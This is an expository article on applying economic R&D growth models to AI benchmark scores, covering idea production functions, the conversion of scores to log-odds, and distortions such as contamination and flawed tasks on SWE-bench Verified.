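# Applying R&amp;D-based growth models to AI benchmark performance

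## The growth-theory model of research and its counterparts in machine learning

R&D-based growth models are economic models in which technology improves through research. Economists developed them to explain why living standards in rich countries keep rising. In these models, researchers add to a stock of ideas, and how much they add depends on how many researchers there are and how much has already been discovered. Since 2020, several authors have applied these models to machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from data. They use the best results on standard tests as a measure of technology, and the number of researchers, combined in later work with computing power, as a measure of research effort. They aim to find out whether and how quickly progress in AI is getting harder to achieve, and what would happen to it if research effort stopped growing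 or if AI systems supplied part of that effort themselves.

The standard tests for comparing AI systems are benchmarks, each of which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A typical benchmark is a collection of labelled photographs, scored by the percentage that a program classifies correctly. The highest score that any system has reached by a given date is called the best score so far, or the state of the art. It cannot fall, and in this respect it resembles a stock of ideas, which does not shrink because published methods remain available after better ones appear.

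### Why ideas drive growth

Most goods are rival, meaning that one person's use of a machine or an hour of a doctor's time keeps others from using it. Ideas are nonrival, so any number of people can use the same one at once. *Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer, 1990) shows what follows from this with the example of a firm that makes disk drives. The firm spends 10,000 engineering hours designing a 20-megabyte drive, then makes 100,000 drives a year with one factory and 100 workers. To double its output, it needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but not a second design. If the firm had instead spent 20,000 hours and designed a 30-megabyte drive that the same factory could make, doubling the design work, factories and workers would have tripled the total storage produced. Economists call this increasing returns to scale, and it arises because the firm pays for the design only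 once.

In a review of Romer's work, *Paul Romer*, Jones (2019) observed that one more computer makes one worker more productive, whereas the code for the first spreadsheet could make any number of workers more productive. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, not on ideas per head, and a society can increase that total by having more people look for ideas. Similarly, every laboratory that reads about a new way of training a neural network can use it.

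### From Romer's equation to Jones's

Romer needed a rule for how fast the stock of ideas grows. Write A for the stock, R for research effort and δ for a constant. Romer's rule was then

dA/dt = δ·R·A

where dA/dt is the rate at which new ideas arrive. (Romer measured R as human capital, roughly years of education and training, and not as heads.) Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of δ·R. So a constant number of researchers produces constant percentage growth without end, and twice as many researchers produce twice the growth rate. The reasoning behind the A on the right-hand side is that an engineer today may have no more schooling than one a century ago but can draw on everything that engineers have worked out in between.

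Romer's model assumes that past ideas help research in exact proportion to their number, a much stronger claim than the plausible one that they help at all. Romer acknowledged this, writing that "unbounded growth is more like an assumption than a result of the model". The proportional form made the algebra tractable, and Romer saw no evidence in recent history that research opportunities were diminishing. He regarded this as an empirical question that theory could not settle.

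If the growth rate is proportional to research effort, growth should accelerate as effort increases. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, found no such acceleration in the record of the industrialized countries. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017 working paper; final version 2020) reports that American research effort has risen by a factor of 23 since the 1930s, while the growth rate of total factor productivity, the usual economy-wide measure of technology, has fallen by a factor of a little under two.

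Jones weakened the link between past ideas and present research, so that a larger stock of ideas may still help researchers, but by less than in Romer's equation. This overturns Romer's main result, that a constant number of researchers can sustain constant growth. A steady percentage growth rate then requires research effort that keeps growing. In Romer's model, a permanent increase in the share of people doing research raises the growth rate permanently, whereas in Jones's model, as Jones (1998) explained in *Growth*, it speeds up growth only temporarily and leaves the economy with a higher level of technology than it would otherwise have had.

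### The idea production function

In the general form that later studies use, the rule is

dA/dt = δ·R^λ·A^(1−β)

and economists call it the idea production function. Authors differ in their letters. Jones, for instance, often writes the exponent on A as φ, which equals 1−β. The constant δ converts effort into ideas. Its size depends on the units of A and R and has little meaning on its own, so the interest lies in the two exponents.

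The exponent λ, the duplication parameter, is the percentage rise in new ideas from one percent more research effort at a given moment. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of new ideas; if λ is 0.5, it produces only about 41 percent more, because 2^0.5 is 1.41. Values below 1 mean that some effort is duplicated, as when several teams pursue the same discovery and all but one waste much of their work. Economists call this "stepping on toes". There is no consensus on the value of λ. Bloom and colleagues set it to 1 in their main results and suspected that its short-run value differs from its long-run value. A field that doubles its staff in a single year will probably see more duplication than one that doubles it over a generation.

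β, the difficulty parameter, needs more care, because it governs two things that sound contradictory. In the equation above, the exponent 1−β gives the effect of the existing stock on the number of new ideas. Dividing by A gives the effect on percentage growth:

(dA/dt)/A = δ·R^λ·A^(−β)

If β = 0.5 and units are chosen so that δ·R^λ equals 1, researchers add 10 ideas a year to a stock of 100, which is 10 percent growth. When the stock reaches 400, the same researchers add 20 ideas a year, twice as many as before, but the growth rate has halved to 5 percent. When β is between 0 and 1, past ideas help researchers find new ones ("standing on shoulders"), but proportional progress still gets harder. When β is above 1, even the absolute number of new ideas falls as the stock grows.

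Economists have adopted the second of these measures, defining research productivity as the growth rate of the stock divided by research effort. *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, a What's New Under the Sun essay on evidence of this kind, illustrates an objection to this definition with a group of cooks who invent one new recipe a year. That is 10 percent growth when they have 10 recipes but 1 percent when they have 100, so research productivity falls by 90 percent even though the cooks find recipes as easily as before. This is the case β = 1. The objection is fair as a criticism of the word "harder", and Bloom and colleagues concede that their paper might more accurately have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. The essay replies that people have come to count on proportional progress, in computers for example, and that sustaining it takes more and more effort,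 whatever one calls the reason.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which applies Jones's model to AI, distinguishes three regimes under constant effort, depending on the sign of β. If β is positive, growth slows as the stock rises. If β is zero, which is Romer's case, growth continues at a constant rate. If β is negative, each advance makes the next proportional advance easier, so progress speeds up without additional people or hardware. Progress under constant effort continues even when β is positive, but solving the equation shows that each doubling of the stock takes 2^β times as long as the one before. With β = 1, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and with β = 0.2, only about 15 percent longer.

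### Growth along the steady path

In practice effort has seldom stayed constant. Suppose instead that it grows at a constant percentage rate g_R, and ask whether the stock can also grow at some constant rate g_A. The growth rate of the stock is

g_A = δ·R^λ·A^(−β)

and for it to stay constant, the right-hand side has to stay constant as well. More effort pushes it up and a larger stock pulls it down, so the two must cancel. Since R^λ grows at the rate λ·g_R and A^β at the rate β·g_A, they cancel when

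λ·g_R = β·g_A, or g_A/g_R = λ/β

Here β must be positive, which also makes the path stable. If the stock rises above the path, A^β outgrows R^λ and the growth rate falls, and if the stock drops below it, the growth rate recovers. The adjustment can take a long time, so a field in which effort has only just begun to surge may be far from its steady path.

The ratio λ/β, called the returns to research effort, r, is the number of times the stock doubles along a steady path when effort doubles once. With r = 2, doubling effort eventually quadruples the stock, and effort growing at 10 percent a year sustains technology growth of 20 percent a year. In Romer's case β is zero, so the ratio has no finite value and growing effort makes the growth rate itself rise without limit. Jones concluded that, for a whole economy, technology growth settles in the long run at r times the population growth rate,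 because the share of people who do research cannot rise forever and effort can then grow only as fast as the population.

### A worked example: computer chips

Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years, or grows 35 percent a year with continuous compounding (the natural logarithm of 2, divided by 2). Bloom and colleagues used the transistor count to measure technology and treated its growth as constant from 1971 to 2014.

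The measure of research effort is the R&D spending of some 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment, divided by the average earnings of university graduates. This gives the number of "effective researchers" the money could have hired. It differs from a headcount because part of the money went on equipment and materials. By this measure, effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014.

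The rest is arithmetic. Growth stayed the same while effort rose 18-fold, so research productivity fell to one eighteenth of its initial value. Spread over 43 years, that is ln(18)/43, or about 6.7 percent a year; Bloom and colleagues, whose factor is slightly above 18, report 6.8 percent. At this rate research productivity halves every ten years. Effort grew at the same 6.8 percent, so

r = g_A/g_R = 35/6.8 ≈ 5

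and with λ set to 1, β is about 0.2. Under Romer's equation the growth rate should have risen 18-fold along with effort, and by 2014 the transistor count would have been doubling roughly every six weeks.

The calculation yields only r, the ratio of λ to β, not their separate values. If λ were 0.75, β would be near 0.15 and r would still be 5. The ratio is enough for a forecast along the steady path, but not when effort changes suddenly, because λ alone determines the immediate response.

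A more serious weakness is that the estimate of r depends on whose research one counts. Bloom and colleagues tried several definitions. When they weighted each firm's spending by the share of its patents that concerned semiconductors, effort rose only 8-fold, which implies an r of about 7. When they counted more broadly, it rose 26-fold, for an r of about 4.6. When they counted Intel alone, it rose 347-fold, for an r of about 2.6. Intel accounted for only 0.4 percent of the industry's estimated R&D in 1971, so its growth is a poor measure of growth in the whole effort. Research productivity fell steeply under every definition, but the estimated returns to research vary by a factor of nearly three. That variation comes entirely from how inputs are measured, in an industry where output is unusually easy to count.

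Returns to research diminish relatively slowly in chips, despite the steep fall in research productivity. The β of 0.2 is the smallest positive value that Bloom and colleagues estimated for any of their cases. For the American economy as a whole they put β at 3.4, which corresponds to an r of about 0.3. Research productivity in chips fell quickly because firms kept increasing their effort, which they did because better chips were worth so much. If firms had held effort at its 2014 level, the equation with β = 0.2 implies that progress would have slowed gradually, with the next doubling taking about 2.1 years and the fifth about 3.7.

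Some growth economists dispute Jones's conclusion by pointing to the number of products. In the models that Jones reviewed in 1998, a growing population of researchers is spread over a growing range of product lines. The number working on each line stays the same, and their productivity may too, even though the total number of researchers has risen sharply. Jones replied that this works only if the number of lines grows at exactly the same rate as the population. The chip study answers the argument more directly because it follows one product and finds the same decline. The argument is still relevant to machine learning, where researchers can move into new tasks as well as improve on old ones. Counting everyone in the field may therefore overstate the growth in effort on any single benchmark.

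### The counterparts in machine learning

Carrying the model over means finding a stand-in for each of its quantities.

| In growth economics | In machine learning |
|---|---|
| Level of technology (A): transistors per chip, crop yields, total factor productivity | Best performance on a benchmark |
| Scientists and engineers (R) | Authors of research papers, or staff of AI laboratories |
| R&D capital: laboratories and equipment | Computing power for experiments |

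The last row is the easiest to overlook. Bloom and colleagues started from research spending, which includes equipment. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) warn in *Estimating Idea Production*, a survey of estimation methods, that a study that counts only authors may miss the contribution of the growing computing power researchers use for experiments.

This method suits machine learning because the field has records that economists rarely get. Bloom and colleagues examined many more technologies than they could report on, usually because they could not match an output to the research behind it. The price of light, for example, has fallen enormously because of work on electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and light-emitting diodes, among other things, and they did not know how to combine all that work into a single measure of research effort over time. In machine learning, a paper that reports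 a new best score is public and dated, lists its authors, and uses the same test as earlier systems. Besiroglu's 2020 dissertation could therefore compare progress on dozens of benchmarks with the number of people publishing in each field.

Machine learning lacks a natural unit of output. It makes sense to say that the number of transistors on a chip or the yield of maize in bushels per acre has doubled, but a benchmark score of 80 percent is not in any obvious sense twice as much technology as a score of 40 percent. A score capped at 100 percent also cannot grow exponentially for long.

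The estimates of r and β also depend on the unit used to measure technology. If chip technology were measured by the square of the transistor count, it would grow at 70 percent a year instead of 35. With the same research effort, r would be 10 instead of 5 and β would halve to 0.1, even though nothing about the chips or the researchers had changed. For transistors, the plain count is the obvious unit.

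Cunningham and colleagues avoid the difficulty by defining A as algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute (the computation used to train a model) needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Doubling this quantity has a clear meaning. By their figures, the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Benchmark scores have no scale on which doubling is similarly meaningful. To choose among a series, its logarithm and its exponential, Erdil and colleagues propose a rule of thumb that A should be whichever version one would expect to grow exponentially, at least eventually, if research effort did.

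## From the best score so far to a stock of knowledge

Estimating the idea production function requires a series for the knowledge stock A, but a benchmark provides dated scores. To construct the series, a researcher has to decide which scores to count and how a score relates to the knowledge behind it. These decisions have a large effect on the estimates, and researchers can't check them directly because A is unobserved.

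### The running maximum

Suppose six research groups report scores of 61, 58, 66, 64, 65 and 71 percent on a benchmark, in that order. The best score so far is then 61, 61, 66, 66, 66, 71. On a graph, this running maximum is a staircase that rises only when a group beats the record.

The group that scored 58 percent did not make the field worse at the task, because anyone could still use the method that had scored 61. Kortum (1994), in *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth*, treats production techniques the same way. In the model, an idea is patented only if its quality exceeds that of every earlier idea for the same product. It then becomes the new "state of the art", the counterpart of a benchmark record. Kortum acknowledges that real patent law is more complicated, but the rule is natural if products differ in only one dimension of quality, as benchmark results do.

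The staircase leaves out advances that don't set a record. A method that scores 65 percent when the record is 66 may be simpler or cheaper than the record holder and may lead to the next advance, but it does not move the line. Knowledge can therefore accumulate during a year without yet raising the record. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022), which studies two image-recognition benchmarks, instead compares each new model with its baseline, the median score of the older models that papers of the time used for comparison. It uses this measure because machine-learning papers commonly report their gains this way, and because an improvement on existing models matches what growth models mean by a change in the stock of ideas. A model can also improve on its baseline without setting a record, so many more papers yield a usable observation. However, the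 size of a gain then depends on which models researchers chose for comparison, and a weak baseline makes the gain look larger.

### Why records become harder to beat

The running maximum also has a theoretical basis. In Kortum's model, and in his later article that grew out of it, *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997), research is a search. Each attempt is an independent draw from a fixed probability distribution of quality, and only the best one matters.

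Records then become rarer in a predictable way. The hundredth attempt is as likely as any of the other 99 to be the best of the hundred, so its chance of setting a record is 1 in 100. Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, compares this with the weather in Palo Alto, where, if the climate is stable, the chance that today is the hottest of n observed days is 1/n. The expected number of records is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, which is about 5.2 for 100 attempts and 7.5 for 1,000. A constant number of researchers will thus set records less and less often, while a number that grows exponentially will set them at a steady rate. Kortum used this result to explain why the annual number of American patents had shown little trend for decades although the number of researchers had risen steeply.

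The number of steps in the staircase does not depend on the distribution, but their height does. Suppose that the chance of an attempt exceeding quality x is x^(−α), at least for high values of x. This is a Pareto tail, and a smaller α means a fatter tail, in which extreme results are more common. Let Z be the best of N attempts. Jones proves that N times the chance of the next attempt beating Z settles, as N grows, into a random quantity with an average of one. Ignoring the randomness,

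N·Z^(−α) ≈ 1, so Z ≈ N^(1/α)

With α = 2, for example, doubling the best result takes four times as many attempts.

The idea production function follows in two lines. Let the knowledge stock A be the best result, N^(1/α), and let each unit of research effort make one attempt per period, so that dN/dt = R. Differentiating gives

dA/dt = (1/α)·N^(1/α − 1)·R = (1/α)·R·A^(1−α)

where the last step uses N = A^α. This is the idea production function with λ = 1, β = α and δ = 1/α, and the returns to research effort are r = 1/α. The duplication parameter is 1 because independent attempts never repeat each other's work.

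Given this derivation, an estimate of β between 0 and 1 does not prove that past ideas help research. Researchers in Kortum's model learn nothing from earlier successes, because Kortum left out such spillovers to keep the model simple. Yet if α is below 1, the exponent on A is positive, so a larger stock goes together with more new ideas per researcher, as it would if researchers built on earlier work. This happens because, when the tail is this fat, the rare attempts that beat a high record beat it by a large margin.

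The size of the steps can help distinguish the two explanations. With a Pareto tail, the proportional gain from a new record has the same distribution as the attempts, and its median is 2^(1/α). For computer chips, where r is about 5, α would have to be 0.2, and half of all records would have to beat the previous one by a factor of 32 or more. Transistor counts double every two years, without jumps of that size. Independent search therefore cannot fully explain progress in chips, and earlier designs must have helped engineers find later ones. The model fits industry at large better. Kortum reports that statistical estimates of 1/α from research spending and productivity are generally below 0.1, which implies a median gain of at most 7 percent.

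Other distributions give quite different results.

| Distribution of attempts | Best of N attempts | Effect of ten times as many attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto tail, x^(−α) | N^(1/α) | Multiplies the best by 10^(1/α) |
| Exponential tail, e^(−θx) | ln(N)/θ | Adds 2.3/θ to the best |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | N/(N+1), on average | Cuts the remaining gap about tenfold |

If the distribution has an exponential tail, the record rises only linearly even when effort grows exponentially, so its percentage growth falls towards zero. If the distribution is bounded, the record approaches a maximum. For example, when scores are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the average record is 0.9 after 9 attempts and 0.99 after 99. Kortum concluded that steady exponential growth requires a Pareto tail.

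Jones disagrees, arguing that new ideas are often combinations of old ones and that n ingredients allow 2^n combinations. If researchers try all of them, the logarithm of the number of attempts grows in proportion to n. The best draw from an exponential tail grows in proportion to that logarithm, so exponential growth in the number of ingredients is enough for exponential growth in quality. Jones cites as evidence that patent counts no longer look flat. The United States granted about 390,000 patents in 2019, compared with roughly 40,000 a year to American inventors in 1915, 1950 and 1985. A growing flow of small improvements fits thin tails, whereas Pareto tails imply a constant flow of large ones. Jones concedes that legal changes may have altered what counts as a patent. New machine learning systems typically combine known components. If the combinatorial account is right for them, λ and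 β depend partly on how fast researchers can add ingredients, and researchers can no longer infer the shape of the tail from them.

The shape of the tail depends on the unit used to measure quality. If x has a Pareto tail, ln x has an exponential one. The same research and findings can therefore show exponential growth in one unit and linear growth in another.

### Removing the ceiling

A percentage score is bounded at both ends, so it needs some conversion before it can stand for a stock that grows without limit. Besiroglu and colleagues assume that a score s is a logistic function of technology:

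s = A/(1 + A)

A stock of 1 gives a score of 50 percent, a stock of 9 gives 90 percent, and a stock of 99 gives 99 percent. Solving for A gives s/(1−s), the odds of a correct answer, so the logarithm of A is the log-odds of the score, ln(s/(1−s)). The growth rate of A is the rate of change of this logarithm. Since the derivative of ln s − ln(1−s) with respect to s is 1/s + 1/(1−s), which equals 1/(s(1−s)), a small gain Δs corresponds to technology growth of

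ΔA/A ≈ Δs/(s(1−s))

The denominator is largest at 50 percent and shrinks towards both ends, so one percentage point adds least to the log-odds in the middle of the scale. A rise from 50 to 55 percent adds 0.20 to the log-odds, while a rise from 90 to 95 percent adds 0.75. The approximation is poor for a step as large as the second, where it is better to subtract the log-odds directly. The odds rise from 1 to 1.22 right answers per wrong one in the first case and from 9 to 19 in the second.

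Besiroglu and colleagues split this growth into the logarithm of the proportional rise in accuracy and the logarithm of the proportional fall in errors. When accuracy goes from 90 to 95 percent, it rises by a factor of only 1.06 but errors halve, so nearly all the measured progress comes from the fall in errors. Near the bottom of the scale, nearly all of it comes from the rise in accuracy instead, and going from 5 to 10 percent also adds 0.75.

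They give several reasons for the logistic form. It reflects the idea that the hardest parts of a problem are making initial headway and then perfecting the solution. Economists use similar functions for contests and conflicts, where outcomes are also bounded. The form also agrees with neural scaling laws, which find that a model's error falls as a power of computing power. If A is a power of computing power and is large, the error 1/(1+A) is very nearly a power of computing power too. The search model also produces the logistic form if every attempt is equally likely to score anywhere between 0 and 100 percent. The average best of N attempts is then N/(N+1), which is exactly the logistic function with A, the odds of the record, equal to the number of attempts.

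None of this shows that the true relation is logistic. For instance, a system that guesses at random on a multiple-choice test with four options scores about 25 percent, and the plain log-odds of that score imply a sizeable stock of knowledge.

Scores on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning on visual puzzles, show how the conversion behaves over almost the whole scale. Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 model scored 3 percent in May 2025. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 percent, according to ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test. The log-odds rose from −3.48 to 3.13, a gain of 6.60, and the odds rose about 740-fold. The odds therefore doubled nine and a half times in 18 months, or about once every two months, while the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years.

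The figure of 740 depends heavily on o3's exact score, however. If o3 had scored 2 percent, the gain would have been 7.02 and the factor about 1,100. If it had scored zero, the gain would have been infinite. Small errors near either end of the scale therefore cause large errors in measured growth, and the first and last records on a benchmark tend to lie near the ends.

### The choice of unit

A deeper problem is that Besiroglu and colleagues set the log-odds equal to ln A, but could as well have set them equal to b·ln A for some other constant b. A benchmark with many problems of similar difficulty would probably have a high b, because a modest advance would solve most of them at once, and one with problems from trivial to nearly impossible would have a low b. Even exact scores are not enough to tell which kind a benchmark is.

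To see what follows, write O for the odds, so that O = A^b. Substituting into the idea production function gives

(dO/dt)/O = b·δ·R^λ·O^(−β/b)

The duplication parameter λ is unchanged, but the measured difficulty parameter is β/b and the measured returns to research effort are b·r. This is why squaring the transistor count doubled r for chips. If b = 3 and the true r is 0.5, a researcher who treats the odds as the stock of knowledge will find an r of 1.5. The 740-fold rise in the odds on ARC-AGI-2 would then correspond to a ninefold rise in A.

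More generally, Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that the level of technology, A, has no natural units, so data can determine elasticities such as β only up to a common scale. Tadepalli therefore uses ratios in which the scale cancels. If output per unit of computing power rises as A^η, changing the unit of A multiplies η and β by the same number and leaves λη/β unchanged. This ratio describes the returns in terms of the work a computer can do, which has a unit of its own.

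Some conclusions hold even when b is unknown. A constant b scales the measured growth rate by the same factor every year, so it does not affect whether research productivity halved over a decade. The sign of β does not depend on b either. Erdil and colleagues solve the equation and show that A^β rises in proportion to cumulative effort, with each period's effort raised to the power λ. This quantity is the same in any of these units, because (A^b)^(β/b) = A^β. But estimates of r from different benchmarks are comparable only if their values of b are similar.

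Switching from log-odds to another kind of scale causes a bigger problem, because it changes measured growth by different amounts at different scores. The table shows the growth in ln A for three five-point gains when A is the raw score, the inverse of the error rate, or the odds.

| Gain in the record | A = raw score | A = 1/error | A = odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 10 percent | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
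| 50 to 55 percent | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| 90 to 95 percent | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.75 |

Suppose that research effort doubled while the record rose from 90 to 95 percent. Dividing output growth by effort growth gives an r of 0.08 with the raw score and 1.08 with the odds. The error rate gives nearly the same r as the odds here, but for a rise from 5 to 10 percent it would give 0.08, while the odds would still give 1.08. Log error is therefore a reasonable substitute for log-odds in studies of mature benchmarks, but not in studies of new, hard ones.

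Elo ratings, which come from chess, avoid the ceiling because a strong player can always face stronger opponents. They are a form of log-odds. A lead of 400 points corresponds to expected odds of ten to one, so one unit of log-odds is about 174 points. An Elo rating therefore belongs in the equation as ln A, not A. The zero point is arbitrary, and adding 1,000 to every rating would change no predictions, so a rise from 2,000 to 2,200 can't be treated as 10 percent growth.

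For the chess program Stockfish, Erdil and colleagues use algorithmic efficiency instead of ratings. They warn that one number cannot fully describe efficiency, because an innovation may save more computation on large problems than on small ones, or on one benchmark than on another.

The choice of scale also matters for the objection that progress may be linear, and that falling growth rates suggest a slowdown only if one expects exponential growth. If a benchmark's record score rises five points every year, the growth rate of the raw score falls throughout, while the growth rate of the odds falls until the record reaches 50 percent and then rises. Linear progress in the score can therefore look like slowdown or acceleration depending on the unit, so it is not a neutral starting point either.

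What's New Under the Sun offers another defense of the growth models. The models assume that a given amount of real research resources, including equipment, yields a given number of new ideas, so constant resources produce linear growth. But equipment improves as the economy grows, and computing power is an obvious example. A constant number of researchers therefore has more and more real resources to work with, which under reasonable assumptions is enough for exponential growth. This argument does not help in choosing a unit for a benchmark score.

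### When a record overstates knowledge

The record score can rise even when knowledge has not. Using the running maximum makes this worse because it keeps upward errors and discards downward ones.

Repeated use of the same test is enough to produce the effect. If 100 systems each have a true success rate of 50 percent on a benchmark of 500 questions, their scores will vary by luck with a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points. If their errors are independent, the best of the 100 will score close to 56 percent on average, and the best of 1,000 such systems will score about 57 percent. In practice, systems tend to fail on the same questions, which makes the effect smaller. But researchers who see their results on a test adjust their methods to it, which can raise scores further without making the methods any better on new questions.

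Contamination, the presence of test material in a model's training data, can inflate scores by much more. SWE-bench Verified is the best-documented recent case. It has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A system receives a description of a fault and the code from before the repair, and must write a change that passes tests it cannot see. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, and its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it.

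OpenAI had noticed that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that reviewers considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called "edit_only" that the problem description did not specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from the project's release notes. The 31 tasks make up 6.2 percent of the benchmark, about as much as the record had risen in the six months before the announcement, from 74.9 to 80.9 percent. Earlier models may have solved some of the same tasks, so the comparison only gives a sense of scale.

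To find out how widespread the problem was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies for up to 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the task in some cases. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so once when given only the task's ID number. OpenAI also found evidence that models that had seen a task in training were more likely to solve it.

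In the same investigation, OpenAI also found an error in the opposite direction. It audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, with at least six experienced engineers reviewing each one, and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. Some tests required details that the description did not mention, such as a particular function name, and so rejected correct solutions. Others checked for fixes for separate bugs that the description left out.

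These flaws greatly affect measured growth because they lower the ceiling on scores. About 82 problems, or 16.4 percent of the benchmark, are flawed. If no system could solve them fairly, the highest honest score would be 83.6 percent. The six-month rise from 74.9 to 80.9 percent adds 0.35 to the log-odds with a ceiling of 100 percent, but 1.25 with a ceiling of 83.6 percent, using s/(0.836−s) in place of the usual odds. That is three and a half times as much progress, so the apparent slowdown may have been caused by flaws in the test. But the 31 nearly impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved show that a system can exceed such a ceiling through memorization, so nobody can tell from the scores alone whether the flawed problems or memorization cause the larger error.

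A correct pass also doesn't guarantee that a project's maintainers would accept the change. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation group METR asked four maintainers of three of the projects to judge changes that had passed the automatic tests, and they would have rejected many of them. If they accepted half, to use an illustrative figure, a rise from 75 to 80 percent on the tests would be a rise from 37.5 to 40 percent in acceptable work, and the gain in log-odds would fall from 0.29 to 0.11. So even discounting every score by the same proportion changes measured growth once the scores are converted to log-odds.

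Changes in the testing procedure can also raise the record. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which labels the benchmark "Flawed", notes that the group significantly upgraded its scaffold, the software that lets a model read files and run commands, in February 2026. Better scaffolds are themselves a product of research, but a jump in the record on the day an evaluator changes its scaffold does not reflect a discovery made that day.

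A laboratory can also set a record by training a known design with more computing power. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the computation used accounts for 71 percent of the variance in performance, according to earlier work cited by Besiroglu and colleagues. Such a record reflects real capability, but much of that capability comes from spending rather than new ideas. A study can account for this by counting computing power as a research input, as Besiroglu and colleagues do, or by measuring the computation needed to reach a fixed score.

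Defenders of benchmark data have some good replies. The model uses growth rather than levels, so an error that adds the same amount to the log-odds of every score cancels out. Only errors that change over time distort the result. Contamination probably changes, since an older public test has had more time to enter training data, but test designers can limit it. OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, on which it found fewer and milder cases of contamination and no model that could reproduce a complete repair word for word. It has also turned to tasks that experts write privately. Researchers can drop the years in which a record is close to its ceiling, or combine many benchmarks so that no single one dominates.

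Measurement error can explain an apparent fall in research productivity only if the error is large enough. What's New Under the Sun makes a similar argument about crops. Research effort on corn rose between 6-fold and 20-fold while yields grew at a steady rate, so research productivity could have stayed constant only if the share of effort aimed at yields fell by 83 to 95 percent. Likewise, if effort on a benchmark rose tenfold while measured growth stayed the same, research productivity could have stayed constant only if true growth also rose tenfold and the scores captured only a tenth of it. Contamination cannot explain such a gap, because it makes growth look faster than it is. Flawed tests and a low ceiling can make growth look slower, so a claim of declining research productivity is weakest when it rests on the last few points of an old benchmark.

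## Combining many benchmarks into one measure of progress

A benchmark measures progress only while scores are well away from the floor and the ceiling. On ARC-AGI-2, the top score crossed almost the whole scale in 18 months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) notes that most AI benchmarks saturate within years or even months of their introduction. The growth model needs a longer series, because β and r can be estimated only when both research effort and the knowledge stock have changed substantially. Researchers have extended the series by chaining benchmarks together like shares in a stock index, by placing models and benchmarks on a common scale, by grading tasks by how long they take people, and by tracking how much computation a fixed level of performance requires.

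### An index of records

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, built the Aggregate State of the Art Index from Papers With Code, an online database of published machine learning results. The index ends on 23 November 2024, when they downloaded the data. Extending it would require a source that still collects results in the same form. Each benchmark in the index is a pair of a task and a dataset, such as image classification on ImageNet. The database held 8,858 usable pairs at the time of the download, but only 1,106 of them had ten or more results. The first improvements date from 2004, but there were only 50 pairs by 2009, the index's base year.

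For each day, they calculate the proportional gain on every benchmark whose record rose, so a rise from 80 to 82 percent counts as 2.5 percent. They average these gains, weighting each benchmark by the number of results it has received so far. Finally, they multiply the average by the number of benchmarks that improved that day and divide by the number that entered the database in the past year. Suppose a benchmark with 90 results improves by 2 percent and one with 10 results improves by 12 percent on the same day. The weighted average is 3 percent, whereas a plain average would be 7. If 400 benchmarks entered in the past year, the index rises by 3 × 2/400, or 0.015 percent.

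The weights keep obscure tests, whose early records are easy to beat, from dominating the index. But they do not correct for how finely the database divides its tasks. Each Atari game is a separate benchmark, for example, so a single method that plays many of the games better raises the index once for each game.

New benchmarks raise the index only if researchers go on to improve on them, although Douglas and Verstyuk describe it as measuring both better scores and the growing number of benchmarks. A benchmark's first score has no earlier record to improve on, so it adds nothing, but the benchmark enlarges the divisor for a year. Over a year, the growth rate of the index is roughly the average gain times the number of improvements per new benchmark. With an average gain of 5 percent and five improvements for every new benchmark, the index would grow 25 percent a year, and it would grow no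 faster if there were twice as many of both. Oddly, if researchers stopped creating benchmarks but kept improving on the old ones, the divisor would shrink and the index would speed up. Douglas and Verstyuk chose this divisor so that obsolete benchmarks would not slow the index's growth forever.

Douglas and Verstyuk report that their index doubles every 2.5 to 3 years, while AI papers and patents double about every ten years. The index's doubling time is hard to interpret because the index uses proportional changes in raw scores. A rise in accuracy from 90 to 95 percent counts as a gain of 5.6 percent, but if the benchmark reports errors instead, the same improvement is a fall from 10 to 5 percent and counts as 50 percent. The growth rate of the index therefore depends on how many benchmarks report errors. Douglas and Verstyuk then use the index as the output of a production function with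 computing power and researchers as inputs.

### A common scale for models and benchmarks

Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, estimates the ability of pupils and the difficulty of questions together from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Ho and colleagues do something similar with AI models and whole benchmarks, and the research group Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index. If s is a model's score on a benchmark, their equation is

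ln(s/(1−s)) = b·(C − D)

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and b the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. The slope plays the same part as the constant b that links log-odds to the knowledge stock, which a single benchmark cannot reveal. When the same models take several benchmarks, one gap in capability has to account for the gaps in score on all of them, and this fixes the slopes relative to one another.

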